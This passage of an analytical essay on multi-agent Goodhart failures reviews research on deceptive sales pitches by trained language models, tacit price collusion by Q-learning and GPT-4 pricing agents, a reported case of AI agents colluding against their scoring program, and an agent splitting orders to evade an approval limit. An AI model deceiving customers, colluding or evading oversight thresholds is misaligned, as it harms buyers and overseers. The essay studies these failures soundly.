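and let exaggeration cost the seller x²/8 in refunds and complaints. If the alternative is to buy nothing, with y fixed at 0, the seller does best with x at about 0.84 and makes a sale about 70 per cent of the time. An honest rival who never adapts gives the same result, because y is still 0. If the rival adapts as well, both sellers settle at x = 1. Each then sells half the time and keeps 0.375 after costs, when both could have kept 0.5 by staying honest.

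Most of the exaggeration in this example doesn't depend on competition. But if the penalty for exaggeration is only x²/20, the seller exaggerates by about 1.5 alone and 2.5 against a responsive rival. Competition matters more when the penalty is small, and El and Zou's simulation had no penalty. They expect that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish invented claims.

### What stayed fixed, and what knowledge would change

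El and Zou's experiment nearly carries out the hold-fixed test. The audience kept its roles throughout the training, and no rival adapted. Deception still rose in most cases, so the measured failure passes the test and a single-optimizer description is enough. A customer who relies on a finished pitch is misled even if the seller does nothing further. A test with the responsive rival would show whether sellers in a real market would push each other beyond this level.

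The full-knowledge test is easy for the customer, who can correctly predict that the seller made up the silicone and ignore it. A developer who wants honest pitches and knows that the audience will reward made-up claims can penalize such claims during training. Wei and colleagues tried this, and after 200 steps the number of dishonest or coercive strategies per case had fallen by more than half. The prosecutor also ended up much less persuasive than it did without the penalty.

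That loss matters to a developer whose competitors are less scrupulous. In the example with two responsive sellers, each does best by exaggerating even though it can predict the other perfectly, so the case fails the test for them.

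## Collusion: pricing programs that stop competing

Sellers competing for customers may mislead them, but they can also stop competing and charge more. If they agree to do this, they form a cartel, and competition authorities can prosecute them. In *tacit collusion*, sellers make no agreement, and prices stay high because each seller expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Manheim's five modes leave out parties that explicitly coordinate. Experiments since 2020 suggest that pricing programs can end up acting together even if nobody designed them to.

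### What a price cut is worth

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. With 100 customers, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The formula gives these results.

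| | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 and 1.47 | 47 and 47 | 22.3 and 22.3 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 and 1.92 | 36 and 36 | 33.8 and 33.8 |
| One seller undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 and 1.92 | 62 and 22 | 41.2 and 20.0 |

At the competitive prices, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly prices maximize the sellers' combined profit, but either seller can earn an extra 7.4 per period by cutting its price to 1.66, as long as the other doesn't react. If the other reacts and both prices fall to 1.47, each seller earns about 11.5 less per period than before the cut. One period of that loss exceeds the gain from one period of undercutting, so a seller that expects retaliation and cares about future profits does better to keep the monopoly price.

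### Programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano's sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. The situation here was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After each period, the program updated one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best next value),

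where α is the speed of learning, δ is the weight on the future, and the best next value is the highest entry for the new situation. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 500, the program earns 30, and the best next value is 520. The entry then rises to 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 520) = 503.6.

The programs knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. They began by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less over time. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured the outcome by the profit gain,

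Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under joint monopoly. It averaged 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 32 for each seller in the table above. Across a wide range of learning settings, it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. When both had settled at 1.78, for example, the other program responded to a cut of almost any size by lowering its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The program that made the cut ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases.

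The programs also priced almost competitively when retaliation was impossible or pointless. Without memory of past prices, they earned only modest extra profits. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could be due to the gaps between the allowed prices. This is good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on the threat of retaliation.

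The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four or more. Some later experiments found human groups of three or four that did about as well as the programs.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market. In each of 300 periods, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. Each copy received its unit cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program. Of the five models Fish and colleagues tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price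 when it was the only seller.

They compared two sets of instructions. Both told the model that its top priority was the user's long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. One repeated the profit goal and warned the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

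Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level in experiments of 21 runs each. With the profit text, prices were clearly higher than with the undercutting text and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the undercutting text and two later experiments.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
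|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text with a preference for early profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit text | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether lower prices sell more units, and it answered yes in all 20 trials with either text. The undercutting text therefore did not work by teaching the model this fact. The two texts differ in several phrases, so the experiment can't show which phrase made the difference.

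In 2025 they told GPT-4 that profit now is always preferable to profit later. In theory, this instruction should weaken collusion, because retaliation matters less to a seller who prefers early profits. The average price hardly changed, and the model mentioned price wars in its notes more often than it did under the original undercutting text.

The experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, took place in February 2026. Fish and colleagues describe its average price and profit as about halfway between the benchmarks. The median price, 1.72, was about halfway, but the average price was about 70 per cent of the way from the lower benchmark to the higher one, and the average profit was only 43 per cent of the way. In some runs, the models probably set prices too high or too unequal to be profitable. GPT-5.2 still avoided full competition, but it colluded less successfully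 than GPT-4 had with the same text. The experiment didn't include the undercutting text, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is equally sensitive to wording.

Wording had an even larger effect in an auction. Two GPT-4 bidders bid on an item worth v to each, and the higher bid won. Competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit. Bidders kept an average of 11.5 per cent of v when their instructions pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6 per cent when their instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often.

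### Retaliation or caution?

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning programs reach without human design. Calvano and colleagues also require a system of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price high. The language models' pricing clearly meets the broad definition, but the evidence that it meets the stricter one is weaker.

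Fish and colleagues tested whether the models' notes affect their prices. They returned to early periods of completed runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence, and let it set the next price again. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised prices by an average of 0.039, and one about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the two benchmarks.

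They also estimated how sellers react to each other. With the profit text, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller predicted a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period, and the reaction roughly halved in each period after that. With the undercutting text, the predicted cut was only 0.002.

Reactions of this size are too small to make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single period. That seller gains 7.4 and, if the other reacts as the estimate for the profit text predicts, later loses only about 2.6. The estimate would not reveal whether the models react more harshly to large cuts than to ordinary price movements. If they don't, they are keeping prices high partly to avoid a price war that would not happen.

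In a further experiment, one seller used the profit text and the other used the undercutting text. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting text charged less than the other and earned more. A language model that is cautious about cutting prices can therefore earn less than a more aggressive rival. Calvano's trained programs had little to gain from undercutting each other, because each was usually close to its best response to the other.

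### From simulations to real markets

Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take several years or more even if each period lasted only a few minutes. The programs began to raise profits much earlier, and a firm could do some of the training in advance. But when Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

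Language models need no such training period, which removes one of the main practical objections, but others remain. Most experiments in both studies had two sellers with unchanging costs. In a real market, a rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and it is then unclear whether retaliation makes sense. New firms can also enter. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain dropped below 0.60.

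It is also unclear how much of the language models' collusion comes from their training data. Fish and colleagues copied Calvano's market, changing only its scale, and the first version of their paper dates from January 2024, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on papers about this experiment. They argue that this would make the problem worse, because research on collusion and records of antitrust cases will keep adding to the training data. That is plausible, but a model that recognizes a textbook experiment may behave differently when it sets prices for a shop.

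Recent work has found other forms of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment which found that language models running firms could divide several product markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also describes 2026 research in which online platforms and sellers, which were not rivals, separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. Fish and colleagues add that Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in 2026 that language models colluded through other means of communication when these were available.

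Evidence from real businesses is harder to interpret. More than a third of the vendors in a 2015 sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing, and Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. But a better pricing program can raise a firm's markup without collusion, so this finding alone isn't evidence that the firms colluded.

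### The authority's failed metric

The market authority has the Goodhart problem. Its goal, G, is competition, and its metric, M, is whether sellers set their prices independently and without communicating. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, partly because economists have regarded tacit collusion among people as very hard to achieve. M was therefore a reasonable sign of competition among human sellers. In the experiments by Calvano and Fish, sellers could communicate only through their prices, so M was always satisfied, yet prices reached the monopoly level and sometimes exceeded it.

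The harm to buyers can be large. With Calvano's demand formula, raising prices from the competitive level to the monopoly level costs the 100 customers about 39 in total, by the standard measure of consumer benefit. The two sellers gain about 23 of this, and the remaining 16 is lost because 21 customers stop buying.

No seller in these experiments was trying to satisfy M, so this is a loose example of Goodhart's law. The programs were optimizing profit, which broke the relation between M and G. The example would be closer if firms responded to the law, because a rule that punishes communication but not high prices gives them a reason to choose software that can keep prices high without communicating.

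Other signs an authority might use are also unreliable. Instructions can produce collusion without mentioning it, as both of Fish's texts did. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024, it replied that it would not help them collude with other sellers, so a merchant who asked the same question in good faith could easily be misled. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, told firms that "The model did it" does not count as compliance.

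Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. This would measure collusion more directly than checking whether firms communicated. If the program is a language model, the authority would also need its exact instructions, since a few phrases can change the result. It would also have to verify that the firm used the program it handed over, a problem that Chatbot Arena had with Llama 4.

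### Who fails when the sellers succeed?

Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure requires harm to the failing agent itself. The colluding sellers don't meet it, since they earn more than they would by competing. The definition can apply only to the authority, which leaves a market alone because it wrongly believes the sellers are competing.

Accidental steering is the closest of the five modes from the authority's point of view. Several parties have changed the market in a way the authority did not anticipate, and its metric has stopped working. Tacit collusion also satisfies Manheim's assumption that there is no explicit coordination. But this description leaves out the most important feature of the case, which is that the colluding sellers benefit from the authority's mistake. In overfishing, the fleets that cause the collapse suffer from it.

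Parties can even benefit from having incomplete models of each other. Calvano and colleagues mention research on "collusion by mistake", in which pricing programs ignore their competitors when they estimate demand. Suppose both sellers raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.92. Each loses about 11 sales, but would have lost about 34 if it had raised its price alone. A seller that ignored its rival would conclude from the small loss that customers hardly mind the higher price. This error encourages both sellers to keep their prices high, and both profit from it.

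Manheim mentions collusion only briefly. He remarks that incentive payments can magnify any of the failure modes, then refers to Dixon's work on how collusion evolves. He is therefore describing the payments, not collusion itself, as the amplifier. He adds, against Dixon, that the failure modes can prevent collusion from being beneficial. GPT-4 occasionally set prices above the monopoly level, which illustrates how colluders can raise prices too far. If both sellers charged 2.20, each would earn about 28.4, compared with 33.8 at the monopoly price.

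The hold-fixed test gives the same kind of result here as it did for the leaderboard. If the programs keep charging high prices, an authority that assumes the market is competitive is still wrong, so its error can be described with a single optimizer. But the error might never have arisen if people were still setting the prices, as they were when the authority came to rely on M. For the sellers, the result depends on whether we hold fixed a rival's price or its strategy. If the rival always charges 1.92, a seller does best by undercutting it, and collusion disappears, whereas a seller facing a rival that retaliates does best by keeping its price high.

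The case only partly passes the full-knowledge test. An authority that correctly predicts the sellers' prices will no longer mistake the market for a competitive one. But it may still be unable to lower those prices, because a law against agreements doesn't cover sellers who haven't made one.

### Classifications that include collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In ordinary usage, parties miscoordinate when they have compatible aims but get in each other's way, conflict when they have opposing aims and harm each other, and collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense. Collusion can also occur outside pricing. In 2026, for example, evaluators found groups of AI agents under test working together against the program that scored them.

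Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors separately from the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. One failure can therefore involve several risk factors.

For the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drew up a list for agents that a single organisation configures and controls. They leave out adversarial settings and open markets. Their six failure modes are:

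- **Cascading reliability failures.** One agent's mistake spreads. In their example, a forecasting agent reads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks to match.
- **Inter-agent communication failures.** Agents lose or misread information that they pass to each other.
- **Monoculture collapse.** Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
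- **Conformity bias.** Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them.
- **Deficient theory of mind.** Agents misjudge what other agents know, want or will do.
- **Mixed motive dynamics.** Agents pursue their own objectives and produce a poor result for the organisation.

Mixed motive dynamics comes closest to the subject of Manheim's list. Reid and colleagues note that it gets worse when agents' metrics approximate the organisation's goals poorly. In their invented example, one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to keep cash out of unsold inventory. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into $9,999 purchases. Both agents do well on their own metrics, while the company loses its bulk discounts and has unpredictable shortages and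 surpluses.

The Gradient Institute's list puts miscoordination, conflict and collusion under this one heading, while Hammond and colleagues separate them. But the list also includes failures, such as the misread chart, that Manheim excludes because they don't involve anyone over-optimizing a metric.

Monoculture collapse resembles the authority's problem in that somebody counts parties as independent when they are not. If five fraud detectors each miss one fraud in ten and their errors are independent, all five will miss only one in 100,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all five may miss one in ten. Similarly, five sellers that use the same model with the same instructions may compete less than their number suggests. Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers all used the same type of program, suspected that this might make collusion easier. In Fish's experiments,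 sellers with different instructions still kept prices above the competitive level, so identical instructions are not essential.

### Seven cases in two schemes

The table applies Manheim's five modes, and the ordinary sense of Hammond's three terms, to the seven cases.

| Case | Manheim's modes | Hammond's failures | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two booksellers' programs | Accidental steering, perhaps coordination failure | Miscoordination if one meant to resell the other's copy, otherwise conflict | The sellers, if anyone |
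| Competition for grants | Coordination failure | Conflict if laboratories want different things, miscoordination if they misjudge each other | The laboratories |
| Private leaderboard tests | Adversarial misalignment | Conflict | Readers |
| False orders | Input spoofing | Conflict | Other traders |
| Hidden instructions to AI reviewers | Goal co-option or input spoofing | Conflict | The conference |
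| Rivals for one audience | Input spoofing or adversarial misalignment of customers, but no clear mode for the rivalry | Conflict | Customers, and perhaps the sellers |
| Colluding pricing programs | Accidental steering for the authority, none for the sellers | Collusion | Customers and the authority |

Hammond's scheme classes leaderboard tests, false orders and hidden instructions all as conflict, whereas Manheim's assigns them to different modes. Manheim's distinctions are useful here because the remedies differ. Publishing every private score would help readers of a leaderboard but not traders who face false orders. Some of Hammond's risk factors recover part of these distinctions. For instance, "information asymmetries" fits the leaderboard well, and "multi-agent security" fits the hidden instructions.

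Manheim's coordination failure, in turn, merges the two kinds of grant competition that Hammond's scheme separates, which also need different remedies. The three terms also give collusion its own category, where the problem is that the parties cooperate successfully.

But conflict and miscoordination don't require a metric. Two companies that fight over a customer are in conflict even if each measures its own success perfectly, so a case can fit Hammond's scheme without being a Goodhart failure.

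The two schemes can describe the same event without conflict. If several traders jointly posted false orders, they would be colluding with each other and spoofing the rest of the market. Hammond's term would describe the traders' relationship to each other, and Manheim's how their victims' metric fails.

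## Whether the cases reduce to single-optimizer failures

Sorting the seven cases into modes does not settle whether the extra parties create new kinds of failure or only cause the old kinds in new ways. The table gives the results of the hold-fixed and full-knowledge tests.

| Case | Who fails | Does the failure remain with the others held fixed? | Does it vanish with a correct prediction of the others? |
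|---|---|---|---|
| Two booksellers' programs | A seller | No if the rival's price is fixed, yes if its rule is | Yes |
| Grants, self-interested laboratories | A laboratory | No | No |
| Grants, laboratories that misjudge each other | A laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Private leaderboard tests | A reader | Yes | Yes |
| False orders | Another trader | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden instructions to AI reviewers | The conference | Yes | Yes, if a person acts on the prediction |
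| Rivals for one audience | A customer | Yes | Yes |
| Colluding pricing programs | The market authority | Yes | Partly |

In most rows, the failing party has false beliefs about the others, and the answer to both questions is yes. The booksellers' price climb is different because it needs two programs that react to each other. The self-interested laboratories also differ, since they waste effort even when they know everything about each other.

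The leaderboard, the hidden instructions and the colluding programs reduce to single-optimizer failures only if the other optimizers are frozen after they have already changed their behaviour. Freezing them late enough can turn a long history of reactions into a fixed environment, so counting the cases that reduce can't settle the matter.

### The argument that they reduce

Manheim wrote that all multi-agent failures are "actually single agent failure modes", but that misaligned goals or coordination failures cause them. He was replying to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original four categories. He called the claim a key point of his paper on the five modes, though he said the paper had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped.

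Manheim is more ambivalent in the paper. He presents the multi-agent failures as additions to the single-agent ones, and says that accidental steering "differs from the single-agent case" because the failing agent does not trigger it alone. But he also defines accidental steering by its result, which must be one of the single-agent failures, and he considers the list of those failures complete.

If that list is complete, another party can make a metric fail only by adding to its error, pushing the system into unfamiliar conditions or breaking a causal link. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart already cover these failures, so the cases with several optimizers would reduce to single-optimizer ones. On this argument, a metric user can treat other people as part of the world that produces M and G.

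*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows how far this approach can go. It models a statistician who learns a scoring formula from honest historical data and then publishes it. The people scored next can fake their characteristics, at a cost.

Suppose the score rises by β for each unit of some characteristic, and faking m units costs cm²/2. If each extra point of score is worth 1 to the person, faking brings a net gain of

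βm − cm²/2,

which is largest at m = β/c. Everyone's score is then too high by β × β/c = β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, each person fakes half a unit, the score is 1 too high, and the faking costs each person 0.5.

Everyone fakes the same amount, so the scores stay in the correct order, and a statistician who knows c can subtract 1 from each. If the cost depends on the percentage faked, people with more of the characteristic also fake more of it, and the statistician has to lower β instead. For example, when faking m units costs cm²/(2x) for someone who really has x units, a published weight of about 1.46 gives the same scores as a weight of 2 would if nobody faked.

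Both corrections follow from one procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how people would respond to it, adds that response to the historical data, and chooses the formula that predicts best. Adding the response is the only change from ordinary estimation, and it matters because standard cross-validation doesn't detect the bias, as Hennessy and Goodhart point out. Cross-validation tests a formula on held-out historical data, which nobody had a reason to fake.

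### What the correction leaves behind

The correction fixes the statistician's problem, but each person still fakes half a unit and loses 0.5 by doing so. Anyone who stopped would receive a score 1 too low, because the statistician subtracts 1 from everyone's score. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium in which the manipulation is futile but continues. Similarly, a funder in the grant competition can choose the right projects while the applicants waste their time.

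The statistician has no reason to count that waste. A planner who counted it would shrink the weights further than accurate prediction requires, because the waste from faking rises with the square of the weight. Averaging several models also reduces the waste. If two formulas each give a weight of 2 to a different characteristic, their average gives each characteristic a weight of 1. With c = 4 for both, the waste per person falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

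The correction also assumes that everyone finds faking equally hard. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study data that become less informative the more decisions depend on them. They conclude that the decision-maker should commit to using the data less than would otherwise seem best.

A variation on the example shows why. Suppose each real unit of the characteristic is worth 2, and its variance across people is 1. Half the people have c = 4, and the other half, who fake easily, have c = 1. With a weight of 2, the first group's scores rise by 1 and the second group's by 4. Subtracting the average rise of 2.5 leaves the first group's scores 1.5 too low and the second group's 1.5 too high, for a mean squared error of 2.25. The statistician can't remove this error even by knowing both values of c, because they can't tell who belongs to which group.

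A smaller weight gives people less reason to fake. Among formulas of this kind, a weight of 4/3 has the lowest error, 0.89. The statistician must commit to that weight, though, because once people have responded to it, a weight of 1.6 fits their data best. If the statistician refits the formula after every round, the weight settles at about 1.51 and the error at about 0.97.

This can still count as a noisy metric with one optimizer. But the noise grows as the optimizer relies more on the metric, which doesn't happen with a working wind gauge. To predict the noise, the statistician needs to know what the people want and how hard it is for them to fake the metric.

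### When every agent serves its owner

The best argument against reduction removes the faulty metric altogether. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model people ("principals") who each delegate decisions to a machine ("agent"). The machines then interact on their behalf. A *control* problem is an agent's failure to serve its own principal. A *cooperation* problem is the agents' failure to work well together. Each can come from poor alignment or poor capabilities, so there are four measures:

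- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- **Individual capability** measures how close an agent comes to its best possible response to what the other agents do.
- **Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the whole group. It is 1 only if they all have the same preferences.
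- **Collective capability** measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close.

An equilibrium here is a set of choices that no agent can improve on, for itself, by changing only its own choice.

In their running example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a road along the beachfront. Sharing a road causes congestion.

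| First car, second car | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

To compare the first car with its passenger, Sourbut and colleagues rescale both sets of payoffs to run from −1 to 1. In the order of the table, the car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and the passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest difference is 4/3, in the third row. Individual alignment is 1 minus half of that difference, or 1/3. The second car's individual alignment is 5/6.

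Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5 out of a possible 10. The cause is mostly poor control. Aligning just the first car's goal with its passenger's would be enough to fix this, because that car would then take the beachfront, the second would still take the autobahn, and the passengers would get all 10.

Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that it isn't always enough. The following payoffs, for any x between 0 and 1, fit the welfare values in the proof. Each agent's payoff is also its principal's.

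| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 − x/2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | x/2 |

With x = 0.02, an agent gets 1 instead of 0.99 by defecting against a cooperator, and 0.01 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 0.01 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 0.99 each. The loss is 1 − x, or 0.98, on a scale where 0 is each principal's worst outcome and 1 is the best. As x shrinks, the agents lose nearly everything, although each has perfect individual alignment and capability.

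Nearly identical interests don't guarantee a good outcome either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for identical lost bags. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus 2 for the person who made it and minus 2 for the other. If both claim 100, each gets 100, but one who claims 99 instead gets 101. The same reasoning applies at every claim above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they almost always want the same thing. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the loss both approach 1.

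Small mistakes can also combine to produce a bad outcome. Each of two agents may get almost as much as it can given the other's choice, even though that choice leaves it almost nothing to get. Testing either agent by itself would show that it is close to optimal.

These results show what can happen but not how typical it is. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, set three of the four measures to 0.9 and varied the other. On average, the principals did better as any of the measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also prove an upper bound on the principals' loss with separate terms for control and cooperation, so removing the control term still leaves the cooperation term.

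The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the claim that every failure among several agents is a single-agent failure, but not to the narrower claim about Goodhart failures. When an agent's preferences are identical to its principal's, the metric M equals the goal G, so no relation between them can collapse. Manheim's definition also excludes this case, because it requires the agent's objective to diverge from its goal or a learned relationship to change.

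A Goodhart failure does appear if a third party uses individual alignment as a metric. Suppose a safety inspector wants the owners to do well and certifies each agent separately by how well it serves its own owner. Both agents in the prisoner's dilemma would get a perfect score, even though their owners do worse than if both agents had cooperated. The metric fails although nobody has cheated, and measuring each agent more precisely would not help.

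### Learners that ignore one another

Research on *performative prediction* gives both sides some support. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, when a mapping app forecasts a traffic jam, it sends drivers elsewhere, so the jam may not happen. Earlier work covered a single learner, and *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended it to several learners whose choices jointly determine the data each one sees.

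The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest figures. Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, including limits on how strongly the data respond to the models. It converges to a *performatively stable* point, where each learner's model is the best one for the data that all the current models produce. A learner at such a point might still do better by accounting for how changing its own model would change the data. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner has already done so.

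The statistician who refits the formula after every round ends up at a stable point of this kind, with an error of 0.97 instead of 0.89. That example has only one learner, so a poor stable point doesn't require several learners.

Whether retraining settles at all can depend on the others. Suppose two apps forecast the time it takes to cross a bridge, and the real time in minutes is

z = 60 − 0.6 × (f₁ + f₂),

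where f₁ and f₂ are their forecasts. Each app uses the previous day's time as its new forecast. Forecasts of about 27.3 from both would come true. If one app stays at 27.3, the other's distance from that value shrinks by 40 per cent a day. If both retrain, it grows by 20 per cent a day. Starting from forecasts of 30, the real times are 24, 31.2 and 22.6 minutes, with ever wider swings.

As with the booksellers, the two apps' rules are unstable together, though neither is unstable when the other app's forecast is fixed. The first app could end the swings by itself if it had the second's forecast each day. It could then solve the equation for the f₁ that would come true, and both apps' forecasts would approach 27.3.

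*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general guarantee for *no-regret* learners, whose average loss comes close to that of the best single choice in hindsight. If every learner is no-regret and uses only its own losses, a random draw from their joint history is approximately stable. The proof is essentially the same as for a single learner, which favours the view that adding learners changes little. But stability means only that no learner would gain by switching if the data stayed the same, not that the learners or their users are doing well.

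### Older names for the same problems

The five modes may not have been new either. The forum reader who raised the overfishing objection compared coordination failure to a prisoner's dilemma and called adversarial misalignment a special case of the *principal-agent problem*, in which someone relies on another person whose interests differ. The reader considered input spoofing and goal co-option special cases of adversarial misalignment, with links to machine-learning security. Only accidental steering was new to the reader, who suspected that somebody had studied it too.

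Manheim largely agreed. He added negotiation, mediation, team-building, evolutionary theory and systems biology to the list, and considered writing another paper on which connections were useful, but worried about the size of the project. The reader answered that anyone who built on his work would have to search that literature anyway or end up reinventing it, and suggested he cite about twenty review papers.

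The reader's advice seems sound, since better answers can often be found in the older subjects. Contest theory predicts how much the laboratories will spend, while Manheim's model only gives the rule for dividing the money. Manheim also concedes that game-theoretic notation could express the failures, though it would require more complex specifications.

Still, these matches are imperfect. The prisoner's dilemma fits laboratories that compete for their own benefit, but not two that pick the same project by accident, since both would gladly switch if they knew. Manheim later objected that although many of the failures are principal-agent problems, some are tragedies of the commons and others involve corrupting another agent directly. Sarao's case supports this objection, since the traders he deceived had never delegated anything to him. A leaderboard's readers do rely on the companies, but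 have no contract with them that they could improve.

The objection therefore weakens the claim to novelty more than it weakens the classification. It also does not support the view that the cases reduce to single-optimizer failures. If coordination failure is a prisoner's dilemma, then the proof by Sourbut and colleagues applies to it, and controlling each agent better may not help.

### Which case came first

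Goodhart's law began with a central bank, competing banks and their customers, so one could argue that the lone optimizer is the exception. Hennessy and Goodhart's model fits this view well, because in it the law is entirely about other people's reactions. The bias β²/c shrinks towards zero as faking becomes more expensive, and if nobody can respond to the formula, only ordinary estimation error remains.

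*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* goes further and denies that regressional Goodhart is an instance of the law. In its basketball example, height helps, but the best player may be 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person would probably be worse. A coach who selects by height alone will miss the best player, but average ability may still rise with height across the whole range. If so, making height a target has not made it a worse measure, and no regularity has collapsed. The critic would prefer to reserve the law's name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

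This is a reasonable reading of Goodhart's sentence. On the critic's definition, a firm that overestimates the best of 27 wind-turbine sites hasn't suffered a Goodhart failure, because equally reliable forecasts still rank the sites as well as before. But readers of the leaderboard have, because the companies' private tests make its ranks less reliable.

The argument doesn't work for every category, because some single-optimizer failures are as severe as any of the seven cases. In the models of Majka and El-Mhamdi, selection alone can drive the goal to its minimum, without a second party. Gao's language models lost real quality under plain selection by one developer. A wind farm that changes the wind breaks a causal link without giving anybody an incentive. The economic cases aren't logically basic just because they came first historically.

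The critic also thought the "adversarial" category was too broad and suggested dividing it, for example by separating rewards that are highest for the wrong outcome from rewards that encourage small changes in the wrong direction. A tax that jumps from 10 to 15 per cent of all income at some threshold has the second defect, because people just above the threshold would keep more if they earned slightly less. Manheim's modes divide the category differently, by how the other party interferes.

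### Other agents in a causal diagram

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz classifies Goodhart problems using causal diagrams, which makes it easier to see where other agents fit. He traces all Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs about how an action affects the goal and how the goal affects its measurement. The optimizer may be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), the form of the relationship (function), or the distribution of unknown influences (randomness).

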